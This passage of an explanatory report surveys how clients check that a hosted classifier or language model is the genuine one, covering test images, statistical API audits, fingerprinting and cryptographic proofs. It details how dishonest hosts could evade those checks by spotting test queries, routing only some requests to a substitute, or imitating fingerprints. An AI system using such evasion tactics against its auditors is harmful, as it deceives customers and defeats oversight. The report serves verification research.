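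Hoque and colleagues adapted released code and used larger classifiers, so differences in setup may explain some of the drop from the original results. But Bai and colleagues also found that tests with five PublicCheck images sometimes missed subtle changes.

### What a collection of old samples is worth

Wang and colleagues tested PublicCheck against a platform that has collected up to 2,000 test images per category and has also stolen the data used to train the autoencoder. They tried five attacks:

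| Attack | What the platform does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold detector | Looks for unusual confidence, appearance or errors when an autoencoder rebuilds the image | At one threshold for rebuilding errors, it flagged more than 91% of pixel-based test images but under 2.3% of PublicCheck's |
| Trained detector | Trains a network to separate the collected test images from ordinary ones | Right 50% of the time, the same as guessing |
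| Training on collected samples | Teaches the altered model the expected labels | Got past under 2% of new samples |
| Detector from a substitute generator | Trains its own image generator, along with a network that tries to spot generated images | Right about 50% of the time |
| Training on imitation samples | Makes 2,000 test images of its own and teaches the altered model their labels | Got past under 1% of new samples |

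Only the third attack defeated sensitive samples. With 1,000 leaked images, the altered model got past more than 80% of the samples. The figure of under 2% for PublicCheck presumably counts only images that would otherwise have exposed the change, since a pruned model already gives the expected label on about 40% of PublicCheck images without any special training.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way PublicCheck scatters its images around many parts of the boundary. Two images that look almost the same can have different labels, so the labels resemble random noise during training. Learning the labels of old images therefore does little to help a model predict the labels of new ones.

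Bai and colleagues also found evidence that retraining on old samples is a poor way to cheat. Their own method also uses images near decision boundaries. They trained altered models on 1,000 leaked images until the models gave the expected label on all of them, but detection with fresh images fell by only about 10%.

All these tests used old images to attack new ones, so none covers a platform that already has the images a client is about to send. PublicCheck relies on its server, paywall and rule against reuse to keep the platform from getting those images in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone must limit how many samples each customer can collect. They suggest ten checks a day for each client, but do not analyze attacks through compromised accounts.

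#### Could the clinic make its own images?

PublicCheck needs only a classifier's answers, so the clinic could search for images near the boundary by querying the platform's service, without using the server. However, Bai and colleagues point out that the model used to make the images may already have been altered. If the platform had been running a compressed copy from the start, the clinic would record that copy's labels, and the service would pass every later check. The clinic could therefore detect only changes made after it recorded the labels.

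Someone with a trusted copy of the licensed classifier must therefore make the images, or at least supply the expected labels. Bai and colleagues argue that whoever does this will normally have the weights anyway, so being able to work without the weights has little practical value. Their own design also depends on a trusted third party to hand out the images.

### Images near the boundary can give themselves away

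Wang and colleagues found that classifiers were about as confident on PublicCheck images as on ordinary ones, so the label probabilities that the platform sees may not reveal which images are tests. This is surprising because a classifier should be much less sure of its answer for an image close to the boundary. Confidence may rise so steeply near the boundary that most of the test images already lie outside the uncertain zone. But then a small shift in the boundary would not change their labels, and they would be poor tests for small alterations to the model.

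Even on the original results, a platform would have some room to cheat. Wang and colleagues found that a detector could recognise 90% of PublicCheck images if it also wrongly flagged about half of ordinary images, a false-alarm rate they considered too high to be practical for the platform. But a platform could use the licensed classifier for everything the detector flagged and run the compressed copy on the other half of the clinic's scans, keeping half its savings. A test image would expose the platform only if the detector missed it (10%) and the compressed copy then gave it a different label (59%), which would happen about 6% of the time. The platform would therefore pass a seven-image test about 65% of the time.

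Hoque and colleagues prove that the problem is partly unavoidable. Suppose someone picks an alteration at random from a given range. Let $S_F$ be the average probability that it changes the label of a test image, and $S_G$ the same probability for an ordinary image. A good test has a large difference, $\Delta=S_F-S_G$. If test images and ordinary images were statistically identical, $\Delta$ would be zero. More precisely, the best possible detector has a balanced accuracy of at least

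$$\frac{1+\Delta}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of test images the detector recognises and the share of ordinary images it correctly classifies as ordinary. Guessing gives 50%. A simple detector that labels an image a test whenever a randomly altered model changes its label reaches the bound, because it recognises a share $S_F$ of the test images and correctly classifies a share $1-S_G$ of the ordinary ones. For PublicCheck, $S_F$ was 29.35% and $S_G$ about 7.1%, so the bound is about 61%.

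That is only slightly better than guessing, but real detectors did far better. When Hoque and colleagues trained a detector for PublicCheck, it recognised 98.1% of the test images and wrongly flagged 1.0% of the ordinary ones. If the platform used such a detector on 1,000 ordinary scans a month, it would have to run only about ten of them on the licensed classifier besides the test images, and a seven-image test would miss the alteration about 97% of the time.

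This contradicts the earlier finding that a trained detector did no better than guessing. The two groups used different classifiers and image collections, and Hoque and colleagues gave their detectors information from inside the classifier. A platform has that information too. The earlier result therefore shows that one kind of detector failed, not that the images were indistinguishable.

#### How much secrecy helps

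The 98.1% figure applies when the platform knows the client is using PublicCheck. A detector trained on samples from four other methods recognised only 54.4% of PublicCheck images, and under 17% on the largest image collection. A clinic could benefit from keeping its method secret. But a public check can't depend on secrecy, and a commercial service like the one Wang and colleagues propose would have trouble hiding its method from a platform that can sign up as a customer.

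A client needs many more PublicCheck images if the platform can recognise and filter them. At the average rates Hoque and colleagues measured, nine PublicCheck images give a 95% chance of at least one changed label if the platform doesn't filter its queries. If it filters them with the detector built for PublicCheck, the client needs 778. With ordinary images, the client would need only 42, even after the detector flags a few by mistake. Under Hoque and colleagues' stricter standard of ten changed labels, the client needs 4,082 PublicCheck images or 221 ordinary ones. In the case most favourable to PublicCheck, where the platform's detector had been trained on a very different method, 66 PublicCheck images met the same standard.

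Later methods made test images more sensitive to model changes, but the images could still be recognised. Bai and colleagues place images where several boundaries meet, because an image equally likely to belong to ten categories reacts to more possible changes than one balanced between two. Moving from two categories to ten raised the rate at which a single image detected a targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier from 35.7% to 65.2%. In *SDBF*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) look for places near the boundary where the model's output also changes steeply. Detectors built for these two methods recognised 99.9% and 100% of their test images, respectively.

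The theorem doesn't explain most of this success. Sensitive samples had an advantage of only about six percentage points over ordinary images, for which the theorem guarantees a balanced accuracy of just 53%. Yet a detector recognised 99.8% of them, seemingly mostly from traces left by the way the images were made. A better generator might remove these traces. Hoque and colleagues tried to build one, but detectors still recognised 60.5% of its images. The images it managed to alter were also hardly better than ordinary ones, since their labels changed 7.19% of the time, compared with 7.1%.

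### When an honest platform fails

Wang and colleagues report no false alarms for PublicCheck, and sensitive samples had none either. They also retrained a classifier on the same data from different starting weights, and found that five samples were always enough to tell which version was running. A retrained model can therefore fail the check even if it is just as accurate. They regard this as correct because PublicCheck tests a model's identity, not its quality.

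The same model can behave differently on different machines, though. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) explains that rounding differences between two graphics processors can change a label. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026), a study of medical image models, notes that such differences are harmless when the leading answer is well ahead of the next one. PublicCheck, however, is designed to find images where the leading answer is only slightly ahead.

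Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *iNNformant*, built images that exploit this effect to identify the type of processor a service uses. For example, a classifier labelled one picture of clothing "shirt" with 50.00011% confidence on an AMD processor, but "coat" on two older Intel processors. The method succeeded for 70.5% of the clothing images tried and 28.25% of the CIFAR-10 images. But they had to search for images whose top two probabilities differed by about a millionth, and most PublicCheck images probably lie much further from the boundary between labels.

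Even rare mismatches would matter to a client who tests often. Suppose a change of processor alters the label of one test image in 1,000. A clinic that sends five images every day would get about two false alarms a year. After a mismatch, it could send five new images before complaining. An honest platform would fail this second test 0.5% of the time, while a model that each image had a 59% chance of exposing would fail it almost 99% of the time.

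Repeating the test doesn't help if the platform has rounded the weights with the developer's permission, because the rounded model will keep failing. The server would need to record new labels from the approved version. In *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues propose test images that distinguish accidental modification from malicious tampering, but no set of images can show whether a contract allowed the change.

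### When only some requests go to the substitute

All these detection rates assume that every test image reaches the altered model. With partial substitution, the provider sends only a random share $q$ of requests to the substitute. If each test image exposes the substitute with probability $d$, then an image reveals the fraud with probability $qd$, and $V$ independent images reveal it with probability

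$$1-(1-qd)^V$$

With the original figure of 59% for $d$, the results are:

| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Detection with 5 images | Images needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.8% | 4 |
| 50% | 82.6% | 9 |
| 10% | 26.2% | 50 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 507 |

More sensitive images would help only a little. If the substitute handled 10% of requests, most images would never reach it, so the client would need 29 to have a 95% chance of detecting it, even if every image that did reach it were certain to expose it.

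The formula also assumes that the provider makes a new random choice for each request. If the provider permanently assigned one customer in ten to the substitute, that customer could usually detect it with five images, but the other nine never would. Customers would have to compare results to learn what share of them received the substitute.

A platform that recognises test images can do better than random routing by sending them all to the licensed classifier. The clinic could avoid this by using its own patients' scans as the tests. After the platform answers, the clinic would pick some of the scans at random and ask the developer to run the licensed classifier on them. The platform can't prepare for this choice, just as it can't prepare for a random vector that the client draws after the answer arrives.

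Ordinary images are weak tests. At the average detection rate that Hoque and colleagues measured, about 7.1%, the clinic would need 421 scans for a 95% chance of detecting a substitute that handles 10% of requests. If the clinic sends 1,000 scans a month, the developer would have to repeat more than two-fifths of the platform's work. The developer would also see those patients' images, and the clinic would have to trust the labels the developer sent back.

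## How can outsiders tell which language model answers them?

The clinic can check a classifier by asking the developer to run the licensed copy on the same scan and comparing the two labels. This comparison would fail for a rented language model that summarises the clinic's reports, because even a service running the promised model rarely produces the same text twice.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software draws one at random according to these probabilities. If "stable" has a probability of 60% and "unchanged" 40%, two runs of the same model will choose different words 48% of the time, and everything that follows may differ too. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

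At temperature zero, the software always selects the most likely token, so its answers should be repeatable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this on two open models by sending 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies. The outputs never matched exactly. The researchers attribute this to rounding differences between processors and differences in the hosts' software.

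The model's token probabilities would be better evidence, since even a small change to its weights shifts them. But in March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service did not return them, and most of the other services that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned them for at most a handful of tokens.

Asking a model for its name is unreliable. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that SOLAR-10.7B identified itself as GPT-3 and that Qwen2-7B, made by Alibaba, answered "DeepMind". They usually attribute such mistakes to training on other models' output. Only one of the models they tested correctly gave its exact version. A host can also add a hidden instruction that changes the name a model gives.

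### Comparing two sets of answers

Outsiders can compare patterns across many answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

Their measure of difference is the *maximum mean discrepancy*. Let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. If $P$ is the reference copy and $Q$ the service, then

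$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y'_P)]+\mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y'_Q)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

The first two terms measure how much the answers agree within each set, and the third measures how much they agree across the sets. Suppose each answer is one word. The reference copy outputs "stable" 80% of the time and "unchanged" 20%, while the service produces each word half the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.68, two service answers with probability 0.5, and a reference answer and a service answer with probability 0.5, so the discrepancy is $0.68+0.5-2\times0.5=0.18$. If the service had the same 80/20 split, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the discrepancy would be zero.

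With a limited number of answers, chance alone produces some discrepancy. The checker therefore pools the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates the discrepancy, repeating this many times. The service fails if the original discrepancy is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, so an honest service fails about 5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues tested five open models with 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia and ten answers to each. The median detection rate was 77.4% for copies with rounded weights or watermarked text. In a harder test, which compared characters instead of tokens, they always detected a swap to a different model, except between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where the rate was about 75%.

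"Model Equality Testing" reports an audit of 31 commercial services that sold four Llama models in the summer of 2024. A service passed if its outputs matched those of either the full-precision or the 16-bit weights. Eleven services failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Together AI service passed, and the paper discloses that its coauthor Percy Liang co-founded that company, which did not see the results before publication.

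Perplexity's services failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Despite this distance, the sample answers suggest that Perplexity ran the right weights at a lower temperature than the customer requested, rather than swapping the model. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, the reference copy varied the publisher and the year, while three Perplexity answers all gave St. Martin's Press and 1988. A lower temperature would produce this kind of repetition.

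### One answer per prompt

A host might notice a customer who sends each prompt ten times. To avoid this, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the host only once and take their prompts from real conversations. The checker instead runs every prompt 100 times on their own copy of the model.

The copy also scores all the answers. It ranks each token in an answer among the possible next tokens, with 1 for the most likely, and averages the logarithms of these ranks. The checker then finds where the score of the service's answer falls among the scores of the copy's 100 answers, as a number $r$ between 0 and 1. If the service runs the same model, $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. If it runs a substitute that often picks tokens that are unlikely under the real model, $r$ will fall near 1 too often.

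To test this, the checker sorts the positions from $n$ prompts in rising order, $r_1$ to $r_n$, and measures how far they are from even spacing:

$$W=\left(r_1-\frac{1}{2n}\right)^2+\left(r_2-\frac{3}{2n}\right)^2+\dots+\left(r_n-\frac{2n-1}{2n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

With two prompts, positions of 0.25 and 0.75 give the smallest possible value, 0.04, while positions of 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.37. A real test uses 100 prompts, which requires 100 requests to the service and 10,000 answers from the local copy.

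Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. For copies rounded to 4 bits, the rank test averaged 39% for a Gemma model, 64% for a Llama model and 59% for a Mistral model. The discrepancy test averaged 21%, 63% and 50% with the same number of requests. For copies rounded to 8 bits, the rank test averaged only 5%, 13% and 5%, and the two 5% figures are no better than the false-alarm rate.

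The discrepancy test rejected Hugging Face's service for a Mistral model in every trial, while the rank test rejected it in 19% of trials. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character one place to the left and disrupted the discrepancy test's position-by-position comparison. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the discrepancy test rejected the service in 21% of trials.

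### Recognising a model by its habits

LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to eight queries, chosen to bring out differences between models. Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap for security testing, because an attacker who knows which model is behind an application can tailor an attack to it. Some queries ask who created the model, some make a harmful request, since models word their refusals differently, and others mix languages or raise a controversial topic. A small neural network then classifies the answers. It identified the correct model out of 42 versions more than 95% of the time, under a wide range of hidden instructions and temperatures.

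A second version of the tool turns the answers into a list of numbers and looks for the nearest entry in a database, so users can add new models without retraining it. Both versions need only eight requests, which cost almost nothing. But the tool is designed to give the same result whatever the settings, so it is poor at detecting small changes to a model.

A model may also be recognizable by the answers it repeats, including wrong ones. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions near the limit of what a model can answer reliably. Most models give the correct height of Everest, while a model asked about a very obscure hill gives a different figure each time. For some hills between these extremes, a model keeps giving one particular figure, right or wrong, that other models tend not to give. On such questions, four models repeated their own earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time,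 while other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

The test has three steps:

1. Through the developer's official service, the checker gets the model to propose obscure names with numbers attached, and keeps the questions that it answers consistently under different settings.
2. The checker asks them all again, counts how often the model contradicts itself, and calculates a cautious upper limit for that rate.
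3. The checker puts the questions to the reseller and flags it if there are too many mismatches for that limit to explain.

Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted itself on 4.3% of 681 questions, which gives an upper limit of roughly 6.4%. A reseller fails at about 55 mismatches, or 8%. One reseller had a rate of 4.3%, the same as the official service, and another had 47.9%.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models and detected all 155 swaps to a model that was cheaper or in the same price class. They had no false alarms in 16 honest controls, or in 28 more in September 2026, but with only 44 controls the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6.6%. Once the questions were ready, an audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried, cost 67 cents.

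Field tests flagged 7 of 28 services on six reseller platforms, and six of the seven were Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five of them, and the more expensive version failed on only one.

### When an honest host changes its settings

All these tests compare a service with one reference set-up, but a host may be entitled to use a different one. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study services that sell coding agents, programs in which a language model reads, edits and runs code. The provider of such a service, not the customer, decides how long the model reasons before answering and what hidden instructions it gets.

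They served an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that its documentation or common practice allows. When they switched reasoning off, the discrepancy test and the rank test rejected every audit of the honest service. KBF rejected 67.5% of audits with one of the model's official reasoning settings. Fang and colleagues had earlier found KBF unaffected by changes of role, temperature and added documents, and had found the older tests much less reliable:

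| Test | False alarms, standard settings (Fang and colleagues) | False alarms, varied settings (Fang and colleagues) | Comparisons with acceptable false alarms (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 1 of 18 |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 11 of 18 |
| Rank-based test | Not tested | Not tested | 0 of 13 |
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| CertClaim | Not tested | Not tested | 18 of 18 |

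Each group's method comes out best in its own trials, so there is some reason to doubt the exact rankings. The poor results for Model Equality Testing are easier to believe, because two rival groups got them independently and the test is designed to react to any change in the answers.

Collecting more data makes this problem worse, because a larger sample picks up smaller differences, including the permitted ones. When Lu and colleagues ran their own measurements against a single reference set-up, false alarms on open models rose from 23.7% to 37% as they quadrupled the number of tasks. Allowing a margin for harmless differences did not help either. Three permitted configurations changed the agent's behaviour more than three actual substitutes did, one of them a copy rounded to 4 bits. A margin wide enough to pass all the honest services also passed those three substitutes.

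CertClaim instead begins with a list of permitted configurations, which Lu and colleagues call a deployment contract. The checker runs the genuine model in each of them to see how it behaves, and rejects the service only if it matches none. If $p_g$ is the probability of seeing evidence at least this unusual from an honest service in configuration $g$, the service fails when

$$\max_g p_g\le 0.05$$

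The checker combines several kinds of evidence, such as how the agent works and which words it chooses, and a single configuration must fit all of it. Suppose a substitute works like the real model with reasoning on but chooses words like the real model with reasoning off. Its working habits give probabilities of 0.40 for "on" and 0.001 for "off", while its word choice gives 0.001 for "on" and 0.30 for "off". Each kind of evidence fits a permitted configuration, but neither configuration fits both kinds. For each configuration, the lower probability is 0.001, and doubling it to allow for two tests gives only 0.002.

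In 18 comparisons covering eight models, CertClaim kept false alarms within the limit every time and detected an average of 97% of substitutes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It did worst on Devstral, a coding model from Mistral, when the substitute was Devstral blended with a little of its predecessor.

The guarantee assumes that the list is complete and that an honest provider stays in one configuration throughout the audit. A provider that shortens the model's reasoning at busy times might fail the audit even if customers had agreed to it. But each configuration added to the list is one more that a substitute model could resemble. A test can show whether the provider cheated only after someone has decided what the provider may change, and for most services nobody has written that down.

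### What a cheating host can do

Cai and colleagues studied how a dishonest provider could evade the same tests. The simplest method is to round the model's weights. Programs trained to distinguish a model's text from its rounded copy's were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Exam-style benchmarks were hardly more useful. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its copy rounded to 8 bits scored 77.8%.

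The second trick is to send only some requests to the substitute. When a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit copy of a larger Llama model, the detection rate of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed under 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy. These results contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who had reported good detection of 8-bit rounding. The results of Zhu and colleagues also suggest that detection is poor, though they used fewer answers and a lower temperature, both of which make detection harder.

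Diverting requests to an entirely different model is riskier for the host. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, asking every question twice gave a 95% chance of detection once the host diverted 15% to 34% of requests to a much cheaper model, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes in the same class as the original, the threshold was 22% to 55%. A host that diverts one request in twenty would usually go undetected.

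The host's third trick is to recognise the test and answer it with the real model, as a platform can with test images. Wu and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret only delays this, because questions leak and a host that sees enough of them can work out what the rest look like. They also cite work on training a cheap model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

Some of these tests are easier for a host to spot than others. A host could look for LLMmap's queries, which are published. Model Equality Testing can use any prompts, but it repeats each one, which could also give it away. KBF's questions are new each time and still work after rewording, but ordinary customers rarely ask for dozens of obscure numbers. The rank-based test is the hardest to spot because its prompts are ordinary conversations sent once, though Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a host that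 knows how it works. Anyone can run these tests, but none is publicly verifiable in the sense of Parno and colleagues, because a host that can pick out the test requests can pass every time.

### Who has a genuine copy to compare with?

Each test needs answers known to come from the real model. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough hardware can produce such answers. Most customers don't have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K2, but a university or a consumer group could run it for them.

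If the weights are secret, genuine answers come only from the developer's own service. Outsiders can then check a reseller by comparing its answers with the developer's, as KBF does and *Real Money, Fake Models* did. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses the same kind of reference answers in a cheaper test that covers 16 models from ten families. These tests can't detect a substitution made by the developer. If Anthropic or OpenAI quietly served a compressed model to everyone, the reference answers would come from that model too, and an honest reseller's answers would match them.

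An outsider can save answers from a developer's service today and compare them with new ones next month, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This would show whether the service had changed, but not whether it ever ran the advertised model.

| Test | Requests to the service | What the checker needs | Works for secret weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 200–250 for one test, ten tests for a verdict | As many genuine answers | Against resellers only |
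| LLMmap | 8 | A trained classifier or stored signatures | Against resellers only |
| Rank-based test | 100 | The weights, and 10,000 local answers | No |
| KBF | 105 to 681 questions, up to ten per request | The developer's service | Against resellers only |
| CertClaim | Six coding sessions, plus extra questions | Genuine runs in every permitted configuration | Against resellers only |

### Checks on companies that host open models

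Developers of open models have their own reason to test hosts, since customers who get bad answers from a host may blame the model. In 2025, Moonshot published a test suite for companies that host Kimi K2, and it has since extended the suite into the Kimi Vendor Verifier. According to Wu and colleagues, the verifier makes about 4,000 requests and compares the results with official answers. It checks whether the model calls other software when it should and in the right format, and whether it handles images, long answers and programming tasks.

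Testing a hosted model on tasks shows whether it works, which is what most customers care about. A host could pass with a rounded copy of the model that does the tasks equally well. The test would also fail a host that has the right weights but a broken template, a fault that a test of short text answers might not detect.

In 2026, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent audited six outside hosts of DeepSeek's language model. They sent 12 short prompts to each host 50 times and compared the spread of one-word answers with the probabilities that DeepSeek's own service reported. The official service differed by almost exactly zero when tested against itself. All six hosts differed by more than chance could explain, with scores from 0.12 for DeepInfra to 0.57 for Alibaba's cloud. The Chinese news site Sina carried an account of the audit that August, 科技行者's *你花钱买的AI模型，真的是你以为的那个模型吗*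 ("Is the AI model you paid for really the one you think it is?", 2026).

The audit recorded six failures out of six, but it does not show that anyone cheated. DeepInfra's version was labelled as 8-bit, so customers may have known about the rounding. The audit compared the hosts with DeepSeek's service, not with the published weights, so a host that ran those weights faithfully would still fail if DeepSeek's settings were different. The scores were also only weakly related to how well the hosts answered hard science questions.

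In a second measurement, Wu and colleagues looked for occasional large deviations, which an average can hide. These were most pronounced at DigitalOcean, where the success rate on command-line tasks fell from 82.6% in the quarter of tasks that relied least on the model to 13.6% in the quarter that relied on it most. This may be because longer tasks give a faulty server more chances to cause errors, or because longer tasks are harder in general. Wu and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

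### An auditor with a secret

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) deliberately return to private verification in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*. Their system, SUMMARK, gives the secret to a trusted auditor and relies on the provider's cooperation. It uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that many services now show beside the answer.

Before the service opens, the auditor uses a secret key to choose a different set of words for each model. It then trains an *adapter*, a small add-on to the model, which makes the summaries use those words slightly more often. To check a summary, the auditor counts the words from the claimed model's set and compares the count $C$ with the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for genuine summaries of that length:

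$$Z=\frac{C-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose genuine summaries of 200 words contain 80 words from the set on average, with a standard deviation of 7. If a summary from another model contains 50, its score is $-4.3$, which is far too low to be chance.

SUMMARK avoids the main weakness of secret test questions. The auditor never sends the secret to the provider and can check the summaries that ordinary customers receive, so the provider has no test requests to recognise. It could also work on a model whose weights are secret, provided the developer lets the auditor examine the model once at the start. Zhang and colleagues report that SUMMARK reliably caught swaps to a model of a different family or size. They define a model by its family and size alone, so they treat rounding the weights as a separate matter.

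Customers cannot run the check themselves and must trust the auditor. The provider must use the adapter for every summary but must not be able to copy it, so the auditor has to host the adapter or lock it inside protected software. Because the summaries are public, a provider can also study them and train a cheaper model to favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues tested such forgeries and found that the method has limits against them, as it does when another model rewrites the summary.

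The watermark also covers only the summary. If a provider generates the summary and the answer separately, it can use the licensed model for the summary and a cheaper model for the answer.

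## Can a cryptographic proof let anyone check an answer?

A cryptographic proof applies to a single answer, whereas a statistical test needs many answers before it can flag a language model service and can't show which model produced any one of them. The platform sends the proof with the answer, and the clinic can check the proof without having a reference copy or keeping anything secret from the platform.

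These proofs work on whole numbers, so the developer first has to convert the classifier to whole-number arithmetic. Suppose one step multiplies an input of 0.5 by a weight of 0.37, which gives 0.185. If the developer multiplies both numbers by 16 and rounds them, they become 8 and 6, and their product is 48. Dividing by $16^2$ gives 0.1875, which is close to 0.185. A neural network layer consists mostly of such products and their sums.

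The arithmetic also takes place in a *finite field*, which means choosing a prime $p$ and keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. With $p=101$, for example, $60+50=9$. Finite fields are useful because two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a checker who compares them at a random point will almost certainly notice the difference.

### Checking a long sum in a few steps

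The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992, lets a client check a huge sum without adding it up. A small sum is enough to show how it works. Take $p=101$ and

$$g(x_1,x_2)=2x_1x_2+3x_1+x_2+4$$

The platform claims that the values of $g$ add up to 26 when each variable takes the values 0 and 1. This is true, since the four values are 4, 5, 7 and 10. The clinic checks the claim as follows:

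1. The platform adds up over $x_2$ only and sends the line that remains, $h(x_1)=8x_1+9$.
2. The clinic checks that $h(0)+h(1)=9+17=26$. It then picks a random number, say 5, and computes $h(5)=49$.
3. The platform now has to show that $g(5,0)+g(5,1)=49$. It sends the line $k(x_2)=11x_2+19$.
4. The clinic checks that $k(0)+k(1)=19+30=49$, picks another random number, say 3, and computes $k(3)=52$.
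5. The clinic computes $g(5,3)$ itself, gets 52 as well, and accepts.

Each round removes one variable. With 20 variables the sum has more than a million terms, but the clinic needs only 20 rounds and one evaluation of $g$.

Now suppose the platform claims 27. The true line would fail the first check, so the platform sends a false one, such as $9x_1+9$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 27. When the clinic picks 5, the false line gives 54 instead of 49, and the platform has to defend a new false claim. It escapes detection only if the clinic picks the one point where the two lines meet, which has probability $1/101$ in each round. In general, if $g$ has $n$ variables and degree at most $d$ in each, a false claim passes with probability at most $nd/p$.

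### SafetyNets

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) applied this protocol to neural networks. It represents each table of numbers, such as a layer's weights, as a polynomial that equals the table's entries at certain points and also has values at other points. Changing one entry changes the polynomial's value at almost every point, so the client can check a whole table at one random point, much as Freivalds' check uses a random vector.

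The client and the server work backwards through the network:

1. For a batch of inputs, the server returns the numbers that enter the network's final step. The client carries out that step itself.
2. The client evaluates the polynomial for these numbers at a random point and asks the server to prove the value.
3. The value is a sum of weights multiplied by the layer's inputs. A sum-check reduces it to one value of the weight polynomial and one value of the input polynomial.
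4. The client computes the first of these from its own copy of the weights. Another sum-check connects the second to the layer before.
5. They repeat this until they reach the original inputs, which the client already has.

The method covers only networks built from additions and multiplications. Between layers, most networks apply a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and is not a polynomial, so Ghodsi and colleagues squared the numbers instead. They also had to replace max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, with a sum of those values.

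Squaring makes the numbers grow quickly. On a set of handwritten digits with noisy backgrounds, multiplying inputs and weights by 4 before rounding gave a validation error of 18.8%, and multiplying by 16 cut it to 3.6%. Multiplying by 64 would have produced numbers above $10^{21}$, but the prime used, $2^{61}-1$, only allows numbers up to about $10^{18}$. A larger prime allows larger numbers but slows down both the prover and the verifier.

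These restrictions reduce accuracy only slightly on small tasks. One network classified ordinary handwritten digits correctly 99.4% of the time. For a speech network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, proving added about 5% to the server's time, and the client and server exchanged less than 8 kilobytes. For batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs, the client could check the results 8 to 82 times faster than it could run the network itself.

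If $b$ is the number of inputs in the batch and $n_i$ the number of values in layer $i$, a wrong result passes with probability at most

$$\frac{3b\sum_i n_i}{p}$$

For the speech network with 2,048 inputs and $p=2^{61}-1$, this is about one in 47 billion.

SafetyNets depends on large batches for its savings, because the client has to go through all the weights once per batch. For a single scan, that would take the clinic about as long as running the classifier, and the clinic doesn't have the weights. SafetyNets therefore suits a developer running its own model on rented machines, but not a customer using someone else's model.

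### From a live exchange to a proof for everyone

Suppose the clinic shows a judge the record of an exchange in which it picked 5 and then 3. The judge can't tell when the clinic picked these numbers. If the platform had known that the first number would be 5, it could have claimed 27 and sent the line $64x_1+32$. With remainders after dividing by 101, the line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 27, and its value at 5 is 49, the same as for the true line. The platform could answer honestly from that point on, and every check would pass.

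A clinic and a platform working together could produce a flawless record of a false claim, and so could a clinic that wrote both sides of the exchange itself. The exchange therefore convinces only the clinic, which picked the numbers and knows the platform could not predict them. This makes the clinic a designated verifier in a live exchange, even though it has no long-term secret.

The *Fiat-Shamir method*, from 1986, replaces the clinic's random choices with a hash. The platform hashes the claim together with its first line to get the first challenge. It then adds its second line and hashes again to get the second challenge. The platform can produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can repeat the hashes and checks later. The platform can't choose a line to suit the challenge, because changing the line changes the challenge. The hash must include the claim, or the platform could work out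 the challenges first and then look for a false claim that fits them.

The platform can then cheat by trial and error. With $p=101$, it could try about a hundred false lines until the hash gave a challenge that suited one of them. The clinic would never see the failed attempts, whereas in a live exchange each one would expose the platform. An error bound of one in a billion is therefore enough for a live check but too weak for a hashed proof, since a computer can calculate a billion hashes quickly.

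Solberg (2026) gives a bound of $2^{-103}$ for the interactive version of *Sable*, a system for proving language models' answers. A platform that tries $Q$ hashes has at most $Q$ times that chance of success, so a billion billion attempts would give it less than one chance in eight trillion.

#### The 2025 attack

This calculation treats the hash as a truly random function, which no real hash is. In early 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the difference can matter by attacking hashed proofs based on GKR, the layer-by-layer protocol that SafetyNets also builds on.

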